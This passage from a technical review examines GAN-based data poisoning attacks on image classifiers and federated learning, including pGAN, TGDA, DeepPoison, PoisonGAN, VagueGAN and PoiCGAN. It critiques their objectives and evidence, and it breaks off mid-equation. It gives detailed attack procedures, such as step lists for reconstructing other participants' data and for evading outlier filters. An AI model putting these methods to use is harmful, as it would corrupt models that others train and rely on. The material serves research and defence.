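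The preference switches near $\alpha = 0.76$. The loss differs by 2.5 between the two images and the logarithm by only 0.81, so an $\alpha$ of 0.5 does not balance the two terms evenly. The right setting depends on the scale of each term, and an attacker has to find it by trial and error.

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried pGAN on two slightly overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one green and one blue. They attacked a simple linear classifier with poison labelled green. At $\alpha = 1$, the poison covered the green cloud. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it moved towards the overlap with the blue cloud, but most of it still couldn't count as outliers. At $\alpha = 0$, it lay far from the overlap. They then trained a new classifier on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones. The poison from $\alpha = 0$ was very effective, but with any detectability constraint the effect was very small. They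 thought this was because the problem is easy, with only two features and two almost separate classes.

### Why a small λ gives weak attacks

In the full objective, $\lambda$ multiplies the classifier's loss on the poison, so the generator minimises $\alpha \ln(1 - D) - (1 - \alpha)\lambda L$. The toy generator then switches from B to A at an $\alpha$ of about 0.58 with $\lambda = 0.45$, and about 0.13 with $\lambda = 0.05$, instead of 0.76. An attacker who planned to insert 5% poison and set $\lambda$ to match would therefore get the nearly harmless image A at any $\alpha$ above about 0.13.

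Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of gradients. When $\lambda$ is small, the generator receives a much smaller gradient from the classifier than from the discriminator, so it learns mainly to avoid detection. They recommend training with a large $\lambda$ even if the attacker will insert only a little poison, since $\lambda$ applies only inside pGAN and doesn't limit how much poison the attacker inserts afterwards. In a test on MNIST with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20% poison, they varied $\lambda$ from a tenth of the poisoned class's share of the data to the full share. Small values gave weak attacks, and the attack at the full share was only slightly weaker than at nine tenths.

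The generator's update step in the appendix omits $\lambda$, which complicates this explanation. If the experiments used that version, a small $\lambda$ could weaken the attack only indirectly, through a classifier trained on very little poison.

### Results on digits and shoes

The main experiments used two pairs of similar classes: 3s and 5s from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The poison was labeled 5 or "ankle boot". For each of five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the researchers trained five generators and tested each one ten times on a newly trained classifier.

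Every training set first passed through an outlier filter. The defender had 500 trusted images per class. The filter measured the distance from each new image to its five nearest neighbours among 20 of these, and removed the image if the distances were too large. The threshold was set to remove about 5% of genuine images.

The attack worked best at $\alpha = 0.1$. On MNIST, the test error rose from 2.5% without poison to more than 12% with 40% poison. On Fashion-MNIST, the error started higher, at 4.75%, but rose less. Larger values of $\alpha$ did less damage on both datasets.

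The classifiers trained on 500 images per class, and the fakes replaced genuine images of the poisoned class so that the classes stayed equal in size. At a poison share of 40%, 400 of the 500 training images of the digit 5 were fakes, which is 80% of that class. The classifier was fairly robust, since it still classified almost 88% of test digits correctly with that much poison.

The stealth results are stronger. For every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the filter rejected a smaller fraction of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones, so filtering slightly raised the poison's share of the remaining data. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator produces mostly common kinds of 5, while real people also write unusual 5s, which a distance filter removes. Even at $\alpha = 0$, the filter did not reject many images, perhaps because 3s and 5s look alike.

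Some of the generated digits look like a 3, and others look like a 5 with some features of a 3. The fake boots look like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots. Some of the genuine pictures are just as hard to classify, so a wrong label on such images looks like an honest disagreement.

pGAN's discriminator could still tell poison from real data better than chance, because poison can do damage only if its distribution differs from that of the real data. A defender could in principle train a similar detector, but would need examples of the poison.

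#### A targeted attack on all ten digits

In the targeted attack, the victim was trained on 10,000 images to classify all ten digits. The attacker trained pGAN against a surrogate trained only on 3s and 5s. With 4% poison, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error increased only slightly. This is partly because only 1,010 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are 3s, so 12 points more errors on 3s lower overall accuracy by only about 1.2 points.

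The attack needs only 4% of the whole dataset but a large part of one class. The 4% amounts to 400 images, all labelled 5, and 5s make up only about 9% of MNIST, or some 900 of the 10,000 images. The fakes would be roughly 31% of all images labelled 5 if the attacker added them, and 44% if they replaced genuine 5s.

With the poison share fixed at 20%, the gap between poisoned and clean classifiers shrank as the researchers raised the number of training images from 1,000 to 10,000. They expected this for untargeted attacks because one generator's output has less influence on a more stable classifier. They argue that targeted attacks and backdoors can still succeed on large datasets.

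### The comparison with label flipping

Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare pGAN with plain label flipping. They considered the comparison unfair because plain flipping takes no account of detection, and they expected it to do more damage than pGAN when there is no defence. Instead, they built a stealthier version that picks the images of one digit closest to the average image of the other digit and gives them the other digit's label.

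pGAN at $\alpha = 0.1$ did more damage than this version on MNIST. The errors also differed in kind. Label flipping made the classifier confuse the two digits in both directions, while pGAN raised errors in one direction only, which gives the attacker more control.

The researchers' reason for leaving out plain flipping is weak. All the data went through the outlier filter, which would have penalised plain flipping for being conspicuous. Including it would therefore have been a fair test, and probably a more informative one than the single heuristic they designed themselves. They also left out the 2017 back-gradient attack because it was too slow for networks and datasets of this size.

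### An independent test

Lu, Kamath and Yu filled both gaps in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). They used all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison and three victim models: logistic regression, a three-layer network and a convolutional network. Without poison, the models' accuracies were 92.35%, 98.04% and 99.13%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The loss filter deletes the 3% of training samples with the highest loss.

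| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| pGAN | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| pGAN, with loss filter | 2.49 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| TGDA, with loss filter | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |

Against neural networks, pGAN did far more damage than label flipping even without a defence, the opposite of what its designers expected. The flipping baseline may be a little too weak, because it changes each label $y$ to $10 - y$, which leaves the 5s unchanged. Even so, flipping caused a drop of at most 0.1 points when Lu and colleagues added as many flipped samples as there were clean ones.

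pGAN's effect is small in absolute terms. With 3% poison, the convolutional network still classifies more than 98% of digits correctly, and most operators would not notice the drop. Lu and colleagues say that a good attack should reduce accuracy by far more than the share of poison it uses, and no attack in the table does so. They also found that two older attacks were less effective on larger training sets, which agrees with the pGAN results.

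The loss filter had little effect on pGAN, even though pGAN's generator learns by raising the classifier's loss. One likely reason is when the loss is measured. The detector Yang and colleagues proposed measures the loss on a sample before the model trains on it. A model that has already trained on the poisoned samples may fit them well, so their loss does not stand out.

#### The right loss to raise

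TGDA (total gradient descent ascent) is Lu and colleagues' own attack. It also uses a generator, which is an autoencoder on the more difficult dataset, but it returns to the two-level problem. The generator raises the loss on clean validation images, taking into account how the victim will retrain. This calculation needs second derivatives, and conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, computes the required product without writing out the Hessian.

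TGDA has no discriminator. Its generator first learns to reproduce real images, and the attack starts from there. When Lu and colleagues skipped this step, the images looked wrong and the damage to the three-layer network fell from 1.50 points to 0.57. In this case, the more plausible poison also did more harm, contrary to what a simple trade-off between damage and detection would suggest.

They also tried a version of TGDA whose generator raises the loss on the whole training set, including the poison. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points, and the two neural networks became slightly *more* accurate. Their explanation is that the loss on the clean images can stay low while the loss on the poison is high. pGAN's objective has the same weakness in theory, yet it did measurable harm. Perhaps its discriminator keeps the poison near the boundary between real classes, where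 a model that fits the poison also shifts the boundary for real images. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the discriminator under the same protocol.

Their timings give some support to the argument that generators are faster. TGDA took 15 hours against the three-layer network and 75 against the convolutional one, while the back-gradient attack, which makes its samples one at a time, took 239 and 2,153 hours and did less damage. The two attacks differ in more than the generator, so these gaps can't be attributed to it alone.

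Results on large pretrained models are closer to the expected trade-off. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) reports a clean accuracy of 98.90% for vision transformers, a type of image network. An attacker who could insert 1,500 poisoned samples directly as features, the numbers the model computes from an image, would lower accuracy by 46.51 percentage points. With the same number of poisoned images, accuracy fell by 6.33 points after the anomalous ones were removed.

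### What the attacker has to know

pGAN assumes a white-box attacker, which Muñoz-González and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most cases. For unknown victims they suggest a surrogate, and cite the 2017 paper by Muñoz-González and colleagues, which studied the transfer of poison between learning algorithms.

The 2019 experiments hardly test this. The victims were trained separately from the classifier inside pGAN, but in the two-class experiments they had the same architecture, including the number of units in each layer. In the ten-digit attack, the victim differed from the surrogate mainly in its output layer. The results show that the poison still works when the victim has new starting weights and a new sample of data, but they don't show how well it works against a different kind of network.

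TGDA's transfer results suggest that the choice of surrogate strongly affects how well the poison transfers. Poison made against logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points but the three-layer network's by only 0.12. Poison made against the three-layer network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.13 points. Poison made against the convolutional network worked on all three models, lowering accuracy by 3.22 points on logistic regression, 1.47 on the three-layer network and 1.11 on the convolutional network. These results suggest that an attacker unsure which surrogate to use would do well to choose the most capable one, though they cover only three small models and one easy dataset.

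For targeted attacks, transfer to unknown networks can work better. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports success rates above 50% with 1% of the training data poisoned. The method trains several substitute models and, without using a generator, adjusts the poison images until they surround one chosen target image in the models' feature space. A victim model that learns the poison images' label then tends to give the target the same label. Misclassifying one image is a much narrower aim than lowering accuracy across a whole class.

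### Later attacks on centrally trained classifiers

In pGAN, the attacker chooses the labels, and some of the images would look mislabelled to a careful person. Later attacks are designed to keep the label believable. In *DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the generator adds a small disturbance to a real image, giving it features of another class. On MNIST, it adds features of a 9 to images of 4s. The 4s apparently keep their label, so the victim model learns to associate those features with 4 and classifies ordinary 9s as 4s.

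Three terms make up the loss, with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + a\, L_{\text{FE}} + b\, L_{\text{pert}}.$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual adversarial loss from a discriminator. $L_{\text{FE}}$ measures how far the altered image is from the other class in a trained network's feature space, and $L_{\text{pert}}$ measures how far the altered image is from the original in pixel space. The trade-off is the same as in pGAN, but the damage term is less direct because it rewards resemblance to the other class instead of the classifier's errors.

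Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 91.74% on two sets of face photographs with 7% poisoned training data. They call the test images that set off the attack "trigger samples", but the attack adds no patch or watermark to them, so it is a targeted attack rather than a backdoor. The attack should also reduce overall accuracy. For example, a digit classifier that misreads most 9s as 4s loses up to a tenth of its overall accuracy. The paper defines an accuracy measure but reports no results for it.

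Two kinds of filter failed to stop DeepPoison. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the defender flagged images that an autoencoder reconstructed badly. On faces, the defender clustered the images by their internal features. Both methods worked against older attacks that add glasses or watermarks, because such patches reconstruct badly and make the poisoned faces resemble one another, but DeepPoison's success rate fell only a little. Like pGAN, DeepPoison depends on the choice of classes. On MNIST, it worked better when the two digits were more similar.

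The evidence that DeepPoison beats other stealthy attacks is weaker. Chen and colleagues test the hypothesis that DeepPoison is worse than these attacks, and treat p-values above 0.05 as refuting it. But a p-value that high means only that the test found no clear evidence against the hypothesis. Most of their comparisons with four stealthy attacks gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.57.

In *CLPA*, Zhao and Lao (2022) aimed to lower a classifier's overall accuracy using poison images whose labels look correct. Every classifier gets some ordinary images wrong, and they treat these images as natural poison. They train a GAN in two phases to generate new images that resemble the misclassified ones. They demonstrate the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report that the images look plausible to people and pass a filter that searches for unusual directions in the data. They call it the first clean-label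 attack on overall accuracy, but *Learning to Confuse* had lowered overall accuracy with correct labels three years earlier. That attack altered the whole training set, whereas Zhao and Lao aimed to insert new samples among clean ones.

This kind of attack does not require a GAN. In *Type I poisoning attack and its feature analysis*, Wang, Chen and Huang (2025) generate label-consistent poison with a variational autoencoder. Its codes follow a known random distribution, so it can produce new samples as well as reconstruct old ones. Wang and colleagues report that the attack causes classification errors in three standard image networks and gets past the main existing defences. In Zhao and colleagues' table of data-poisoning methods, the two newest generative attacks still use GANs, one against a classifier of grapevine images and the other against a system that recommends cloud software interfaces.

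## PoisonGAN and the use of the shared model as a discriminator

A pGAN attacker needs real images of the class it imitates, because its discriminator learns from them. A malicious client in federated learning may have no such images. *PoisonGAN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using the shared model as the discriminator, since that model has already learned from the other clients' images.

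The idea of using the shared model as a discriminator comes from privacy research. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) used it to find out what another participant's private images looked like. They believed this was the first malicious use of a GAN. Their attack already trained the shared model on mislabelled fakes, so it needed only a small change to become a poisoning attack.

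### Reconstructing another participant's class

Hitaj and colleagues attacked an earlier form of joint training in which participants take turns. Each downloads some or all of the shared parameters, trains on its own data, and uploads some or all of the changes. The participants agree beforehand on the network's architecture and labels. In the simplest example, the victim holds images of 3s and 1s. The attacker holds only 1s and wants to see what the victim's 3s look like. The attacker also declares an extra label, c, for which no real images exist.

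On each of its turns, the attacker goes through five steps:

1. It downloads the shared parameters and updates its local model.
2. It copies this model to use as the discriminator.
3. It trains a generator to produce images that the copy classifies as 3s.
4. It gives the generated images the label c, adds them to its own data and trains its local model on the mixture.
5. It uploads the changes, as an honest participant would.

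The fourth step makes the victim reveal more. The shared model has learned to give 3-like images the label c, so it mislabels some of the victim's real 3s. The victim's ordinary training corrects these errors by making the model rely more on the details that distinguish real 3s from the fakes. Those details enter the shared parameters, which the attacker downloads on its next turn. Hitaj and colleagues compared this attack with a passive version that trains a generator but injects nothing. After 50 training passes per participant, the active attack gave much clearer digits.

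In the main MNIST test, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9 plus the extra label. The researchers also used the AT&T dataset of 400 photographs of 40 people. In one test with 41 participants, the 40 honest participants each held photographs of a different person and the attacker had no data. The generator still produced a recognisable image of the victim's face. The faces were noisier when participants shared only a small part of their parameters, because the dataset is small and the shared model became less accurate.

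The evidence is mostly visual, with generated digits printed beside the closest real ones. Hitaj and colleagues expected the attack to work equally well in federated learning because every device eventually downloads the trained model, but they ran their experiments on the older turn-taking system.

### Why a classifier can do the discriminator's job

A digit classifier, unlike a discriminator, has no output for "fake". It gives a probability for each of the ten digits, and these add up to 1. It has to label even random noise as some digit, so a high probability for 3 doesn't mean that the image looks like a 3.

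The extra label fixes this because the attacker trains the model to give generated images the label c, while the victim trains it to give real 3s the label 3. The model therefore learns to separate real 3s from generated ones, as a discriminator does. *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) compares this with earlier work by Salimans and colleagues, in which a single network also served as classifier and discriminator.

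If $f_3(x)$ is the probability that the copied model gives to the label 3, a suitable loss for the generator is

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_z[\log f_3(G(z))].$$

The attacker has all the copy's weights, so it can calculate how each pixel of a generated image affects this loss and use that to work out how to change the generator, without needing any real 3s.

Suppose the generator makes a blurry shape, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.2 for 3, 0.7 for c and 0.1 for all the other digits together. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Without the label c, and with the same relative probabilities among the digits, the probability of a 3 would be 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, and the loss would be only 0.41. Training would then do much less to improve the shape.

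A more direct method, called model inversion, skips the generator and adjusts the pixels of one image until a trained model classifies it confidently. Hitaj and colleagues found that model inversion produced no clear digits with a convolutional network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, while a GAN did. The comparison favored the GAN, because its discriminator trained alongside its generator, whereas model inversion used only the finished network. Still, a search guided by a classifier alone can go wrong, because many inputs that a network confidently labels as a 3 look nothing like one. A generator is probably less likely to produce such inputs, because it has to turn every noise vector into an acceptable image with the same weights.

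The generator can only be as good as the shared model. At the start of training, the model's weights are random, so its gradient contains no information about 3s. As honest participants train it, the weights begin to reflect the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Hitaj and colleagues saw good images once the model's accuracy reached 80%.

Their tests with differential privacy support the same conclusion. Differential privacy adds noise to what participants share so that no single record has much influence, and a smaller privacy budget $\epsilon$ means more noise. At budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter, the models took longer to train but the generator still worked. At 0.01, the generator failed, but so did the joint training, since the model's accuracy never rose.

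An attacker who relies on this method therefore has to wait until the global model is fairly accurate. Waiting is only a small disadvantage if the attacker also plans to scale their update, because scaling works best when the model has nearly finished learning.

### Typical images instead of private records

In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) disputed how much private information this attack reveals. They argued that the generator produces a typical member of a class, never a training image, and saw no evidence that it could distinguish a training image from other members of the same class. A typical image resembles the private ones when all members of a class look alike, as with handwritten 9s or a face-recognition class whose pictures all show the same person.

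When Melis and colleagues ran a GAN attack on a model that classifies faces by gender, the GAN generated a generic female face. An attacker could not have used it to tell whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training data. Hitaj and colleagues had a similar result with the horse class of CIFAR-10. An attacker could learn from their images that the class contains animals, probably horses, but not much more.

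This is a strong objection to the attack as a way of stealing records, but it hardly matters for poisoning. An attacker who wants the model to classify 1s as 7s doesn't need the particular 1s on someone else's phone, only images similar enough to ordinary 1s that training on them with the wrong label also changes how the model classifies real ones. Typical images work well for this. Some later accounts confuse generating typical images with copying records. Agrawal, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System*, describe a GAN poisoning attack as one that clones the private data, which is more than the method can do.

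Melis and colleagues also object that the active attack assumes one participant holds all the data for the target class, and they knew of no real deployment where this was true. A poisoner doesn't need that assumption either. If many clients hold 1s, the global model learns what their 1s have in common, and the generator can learn those common features from the model.

### From reconstruction to poisoning

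The label c is artificial, so confusing 3s with it does limited harm to the finished model. If the attacker gives the fakes a real label instead, such as 7, the attack becomes label flipping with generated images. *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a GAN for this attack.

The attacker joins as an ordinary client and at first behaves like one while training a GAN to imitate the other clients' samples. It then uses the generated samples to produce a poisoned update, which it scales up and sends to the server. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes an attack with the same two stages and classes it with attacks that alter training samples rather than those that only change labels.

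Jiale Zhang, Bing Chen and Shui Yu, three of the five authors, developed the idea further with two new colleagues in *PoisonGAN* (2021). The paper deals with edge computing, where phones, sensors and other small devices train a model near where they collect the data. A separate data-generation method, Data_Gen, uses the global model's repeatedly updated parameters to generate samples of the class the attacker is interested in. The attacker then flips the labels of these samples or uses them for a backdoor, where they can serve as the images that carry the trigger.

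The abstracts of the two papers contain very few figures. According to the 2019 abstract, the global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both the main task and the poisoning task, where accuracy is in effect the attack success rate. This result is hard to judge because the abstract omits the dataset, the number of clients, the share of malicious clients and the accuracy without an attack. A main-task accuracy of 80% would be a conspicuous drop on MNIST, where even simple networks exceed 95%, but it would be respectable on CIFAR-10. The abstract of *PoisonGAN* describes both label flipping and backdoors as effective on a federated prototype but gives no numbers.

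Later descriptions of PoisonGAN add little. Agrawal and colleagues write that its effect on the global model grows as the client generates more poisoned data, but they don't say by how much. Later groups have rerun PoisonGAN as a baseline for their own attacks, and the scores they report for it are a better guide to its strength.

Label flipping makes the discriminator less useful to the generator as the attack succeeds. Once the global model starts to classify 1s as 7s, ordinary 1s no longer score highly as 1s, so the next copy of the model is a worse guide to what a 1 looks like. A backdoor attack avoids this problem because it leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged, even when it succeeds.

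### What the attacker needs

#### Selection by the server

The attacker has to receive a reasonably accurate model and later send back a poisoned update. This is easy in a small federation, where the server selects each client often. But if the server draws 100 of a million phones each round, a given phone has about a 90% chance of never taking part in 1,000 rounds, so the attacker would need to control many phones.

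However, the attacker doesn't need to participate constantly to train the generator. It can keep training against one copy of the model, and if the operator installs the finished model on every device, the attacker may get a copy without ever being selected. Repeated selection matters more for the active version of the attack, in which honest clients have to respond to the fakes, and for renewing the poisoning as honest training gradually undoes it.

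Agrawal and colleagues note that most of the small devices used in such networks cannot support continuous training of deep models, so a sensor could hardly train a GAN as well. But an attacker who controls the sensor can copy the global model to a faster computer and train the generator there.

#### A class whose members look alike

Handwritten digits and photographs of one person suit the method unusually well because the images in each class look alike. A class such as "female" or "horse" covers many different appearances, and mode collapse could leave the generator producing only one of them. This would seriously limit a targeted attack, which aims to change how the model labels the whole class. Training on a hundred nearly identical horse images labelled "truck" might cause the model to mislabel similar images but not other horses.

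There is some evidence that generated data can help on harder images. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack* (2023), which also uses a GAN, reports effective backdoors on CIFAR-10 and a set of faces from YouTube videos as well as on MNIST.

#### Enough influence on the average

Honest clients' updates dilute generated poison just as they dilute any other poison. In a hypothetical example, 20 clients train on 600 images each, and each of the 19 honest clients has 60 correctly labelled 1s, for a total of 1,140. The attacker has no real 1s, so it generates 200 and labels them 7. If averaging the updates worked exactly like pooling the data, only 15% of the 1s would have the wrong label, and the model would probably still learn to classify 1s correctly.

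Now suppose that only three of the honest clients have any 1s. Together they contribute 180, which is fewer than the attacker's 200, so most of the 1s in that round have the wrong label. A class that few clients hold is therefore easier to poison, but it is also harder to imitate, because the global model was trained on fewer examples of it and has probably learned it less well.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites work that found data poisoning with wrong labels can be largely ineffective because aggregation dilutes it. The 2019 attack avoids this dilution by scaling its update, so it is unclear how much the GAN contributes to the result. A scaled update can replace the global model whether the attacker trained it on generated or real images. Separating the effect of the GAN from that of scaling would require comparing four attackers, using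 generated or real images, with or without scaling.

*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two attacks. In one, malicious clients scale an update that pushes the model towards random guessing. In the other, the attacker uses a conditional GAN to generate digits missing from its own data, then trains on them with wrong labels.

#### A server that accepts the update

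A server with a robust aggregation rule may discard or shrink a scaled update. Secure aggregation gives no protection here, because the attacker needs only the combined model, which it receives anyway.

Limiting what the generator can learn is also difficult. Hitaj and colleagues thought that differential privacy would stop their attack if it hid a participant's whole contribution instead of a single record, but they did not know how to build such a system that worked. When Melis and colleagues tried this approach, the joint model failed to converge. The method they used works with thousands of users, many more than their experiments had.

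### The objection that it is only data augmentation

*A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, argues that PoisonGAN uses its GAN for data augmentation (enlarging a training set with artificial samples) and not for an actual attack. On this view, PoisonGAN is ordinary label flipping with more images.

This description is largely right for the label-flipping version. In pGAN, the generator learns to raise a classifier's loss, whereas PoisonGAN's generator learns to imitate a class, and the harm comes from the wrong label or trigger added afterwards. If the attacker already had plenty of real 1s, it could relabel those and would probably do at least as well.

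Label flipping is simple, but a client that holds no 1s cannot flip their labels. *PoisonGAN* presents its generator as a way to reduce what an attacker needs, and other researchers value GANs for the same reason. In *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*, Hao, Hussain and colleagues point out that existing security tests of federated learning assume the attacker knows how the data are distributed. Their attacker uses a GAN to build a dataset similar to the other participants' data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* likewise says that GAN-based attacks let malicious clients work from limited data.

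The 2023 backdoor attack generates its data in an independent step, which its designers present as an advantage. They say other attackers could add that step to existing backdoor methods to make them more effective and harder to detect when the clients' data differ. The step is a form of data augmentation, but it can still make an attack stronger.

The generator adds less when the attacker can get suitable images elsewhere. Anyone can download MNIST or write a few hundred 1s by hand, and pictures of horses and trucks are just as easy to find, so a real attacker would not need a generator for these classes. PoisonGAN is much easier to justify when the class is private and its members look alike, such as the face of someone with no public photographs, or a particular defect on one company's production line. A useful test would compare generated images with public substitutes on such a class,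 and measure how many real images the attacker would need to do the same damage as the generated ones.

The 2024 paper also considers PoisonGAN easy to detect, and realistic images do little to prevent this. In pGAN's setting, a convincing image of a 5 may get past a filter, but a federated server receives only the model update, and even a perfect image of a 1 labeled as a 7 can produce an unusual update.

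## Later GAN attacks on federated learning: VagueGAN and PoiCGAN

Two attacks published after PoisonGAN train the GAN itself to produce harmful samples. *VagueGAN* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator to make deliberately poor samples with correct-looking labels to lower the global model's overall accuracy. *PoiCGAN* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to cause one error that the attacker chooses. Its generator produces images of one class when the attacker asks for another, so every fake already has the wrong label.

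### VagueGAN's objective

A malicious client using VagueGAN trains a GAN on its own data, replaces some or all of those data with generated samples, and then trains and uploads a model as an honest client would. The extended version of the attack, in *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure*, controls the quality of the samples with a suppression factor $\kappa$. Apart from a constant that has no effect on training, the objective is

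$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - (1+\kappa)\,D(G(z)))].$$

When $\kappa = 0$, this is the ordinary GAN objective. A larger $\kappa$ penalises the discriminator more for rating a fake as real. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.5 of being real, the second term is ln 0.5 = −0.69 in an ordinary GAN and ln 0.25 = −1.39 when $\kappa = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues say the change softens the contest between the two networks, so that the generator can leave harmful disturbances in its samples. The attacker can use $\kappa$ to balance damage against concealment, as with $\alpha$ in pGAN.

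In theory, $\kappa$ shouldn't have this effect. Let $D' = (1+\kappa)D$. The second term becomes $\log(1 - D')$ and the first becomes $\log D' - \log(1+\kappa)$. Since $\log(1+\kappa)$ is constant, the objective is equivalent to that of an ordinary GAN with a rescaled discriminator. At the ideal optimum, the discriminator gives every sample a score of $1/(2(1+\kappa))$, which is one third when $\kappa = 0.5$, and the generator still copies the real data perfectly. The 2024 paper instead derives a relation between the densities of real and generated samples that cannot hold, because both densities must integrate to 1.

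The vagueness must therefore come from training that falls short of the ideal. A discriminator usually outputs values between 0 and 1, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the logarithm is undefined for any fake that scores above two thirds. The software has to cut off such values somehow, and the gradients become very large just below the limit. So $\kappa$ can easily unbalance the training, but the theory doesn't predict how vague the samples will be.

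### Why vague samples lower accuracy

A sample with an acceptable label can still do harm. Suppose a model distinguishes 7s from 1s only by the brightness of the horizontal bar at the top. Real 1s range from 0 to 0.45, because some people add a small stroke, and real 7s range from 0.55 to 1. Honest clients put the boundary at 0.5. A malicious client trains on vague 7s whose bars have faded to about 0.3. A person would still accept the label 7, but a model that fits these images must lower its boundary, say to 0.25, and then misclassifies many ordinary 1s as 7s.

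Averaging reduces this error. If one client in ten is malicious, the average boundary is 0.475, and the model still classifies every real digit correctly. If three in ten are malicious, the boundary is 0.425, and the model misclassifies the 1s with the longest strokes. The attack therefore does the most harm where real classes lie close together, and it needs more malicious clients where they are well separated.

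Vague samples also do harm by replacing useful ones. A client that trains on poor images does little to help the global model recognize the digits it holds, and if few other clients hold those digits, the global model learns them badly. This loss would occur even if the client dropped out, so a good test of VagueGAN would compare it with a federation in which the malicious clients send nothing.

The 2024 paper also has an unsupervised variant for data without labels. An attacker cannot flip labels there, but can still use vagueness because it is a property of the sample itself.

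### The evidence for VagueGAN

The main experiments used five datasets and 60 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled 3 to 18 of the clients (5% to 30%), and the researchers tested both IID and non-IID data. They compared VagueGAN with label flipping, PoisonGAN and plain noise. They report that VagueGAN generally lowered accuracy more than these attacks did, was much stealthier, and required little computation. The comparison with plain noise matters most for the design, because an attacker who could do equal damage by adding noise to its own images would not need a GAN.

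The share of malicious clients ranges from 5% to 30%, and results at 30% are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with 5%. If the server draws clients at random, about 57% of rounds contain no attacker when 3 of the 60 clients are malicious. When 18 are malicious, only about 2% of rounds contain no attacker, and the average round has three malicious clients.

The claim of stealth holds better for the GAN-generated samples than for the model updates trained on them. These updates resemble one another, and the 2024 paper bases its own defence on that similarity.

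*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tested VagueGAN on records of network traffic, which the model classified as benign or malicious. One client in ten was an attacker, and 1% to 5% of its data was poisoned. On the CIC dataset, the global model's accuracy fell from 96.80% to 19.61% with 1% poisoned data and to 12.01% with 5%. On the UNSW dataset, it fell from 80.27% to 17.60% with 1%.

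These figures are hard to believe. One percent of one client's data is about 840 of the 838,861 training records, or 0.1%, and the server averages that client's model with nine honest ones. The same experiments gave erratic results for label flipping. On CIC, accuracy was 4.28% when the attacker flipped 1% of its labels, 96.80% when it flipped 3%, and 3.20% when it flipped 10%. The last two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave every record one label in the first case and the other label in the second.

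The losses also suggest this. Without any attack, the clients' average loss on CIC was 0.64, close to the 0.69 (ln 2) of a model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half. The models may have learned so little that a small disturbance could reverse their answers. Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that a server would easily notice VagueGAN, but they judge this mainly from the fall in accuracy. Their abstract contradicts their results, saying that the attack did not significantly affect accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence of how strong or how visible VagueGAN is.

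### How PoiCGAN produces mislabelled images

PoiCGAN is aimed at factories and utilities that jointly train a model to recognise defects or surface textures. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class, and wants the global model to read the first as the second. Suppose it wants the model to classify scratches on steel as patches. It trains a conditional GAN by repeating four steps:

1. It takes real images from the malicious clients' data, changes the label of every scratch image to "patches", and leaves the other labels alone.
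2. The generator receives random noise and the label "patches", and produces an image.
3. The discriminator learns to accept the relabelled scratches and the correctly labelled images of other classes as real, and to reject the generated images.
4. The generator changes its weights so that the discriminator accepts more of its images.

If $s$ is the source class and $t$ the target label, the discriminator minimises

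$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_i \mid y_i)] - \mathbb{E}[\log D(x_s \mid t)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t))], \qquad i \neq s.$$

The middle term is the new one. An ordinary conditional discriminator would reject an image of a scratch labelled "patches" because the image doesn't match the label. This discriminator learns to classify that pair as genuine, so the generator can get its images accepted by drawing scratches when given the label "patches".

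The generator's loss has the wrong sign in the paper. Liu and colleagues print it as $-\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t))]$ and minimise it by gradient descent. For an image that the discriminator rejects with $D = 0.1$, this loss is 0.11, and for a convincing one with $D = 0.9$ it is 2.30. The generator would learn to make images that the discriminator recognises as fake. The intended loss must be

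$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z \mid t) \mid t)],$$

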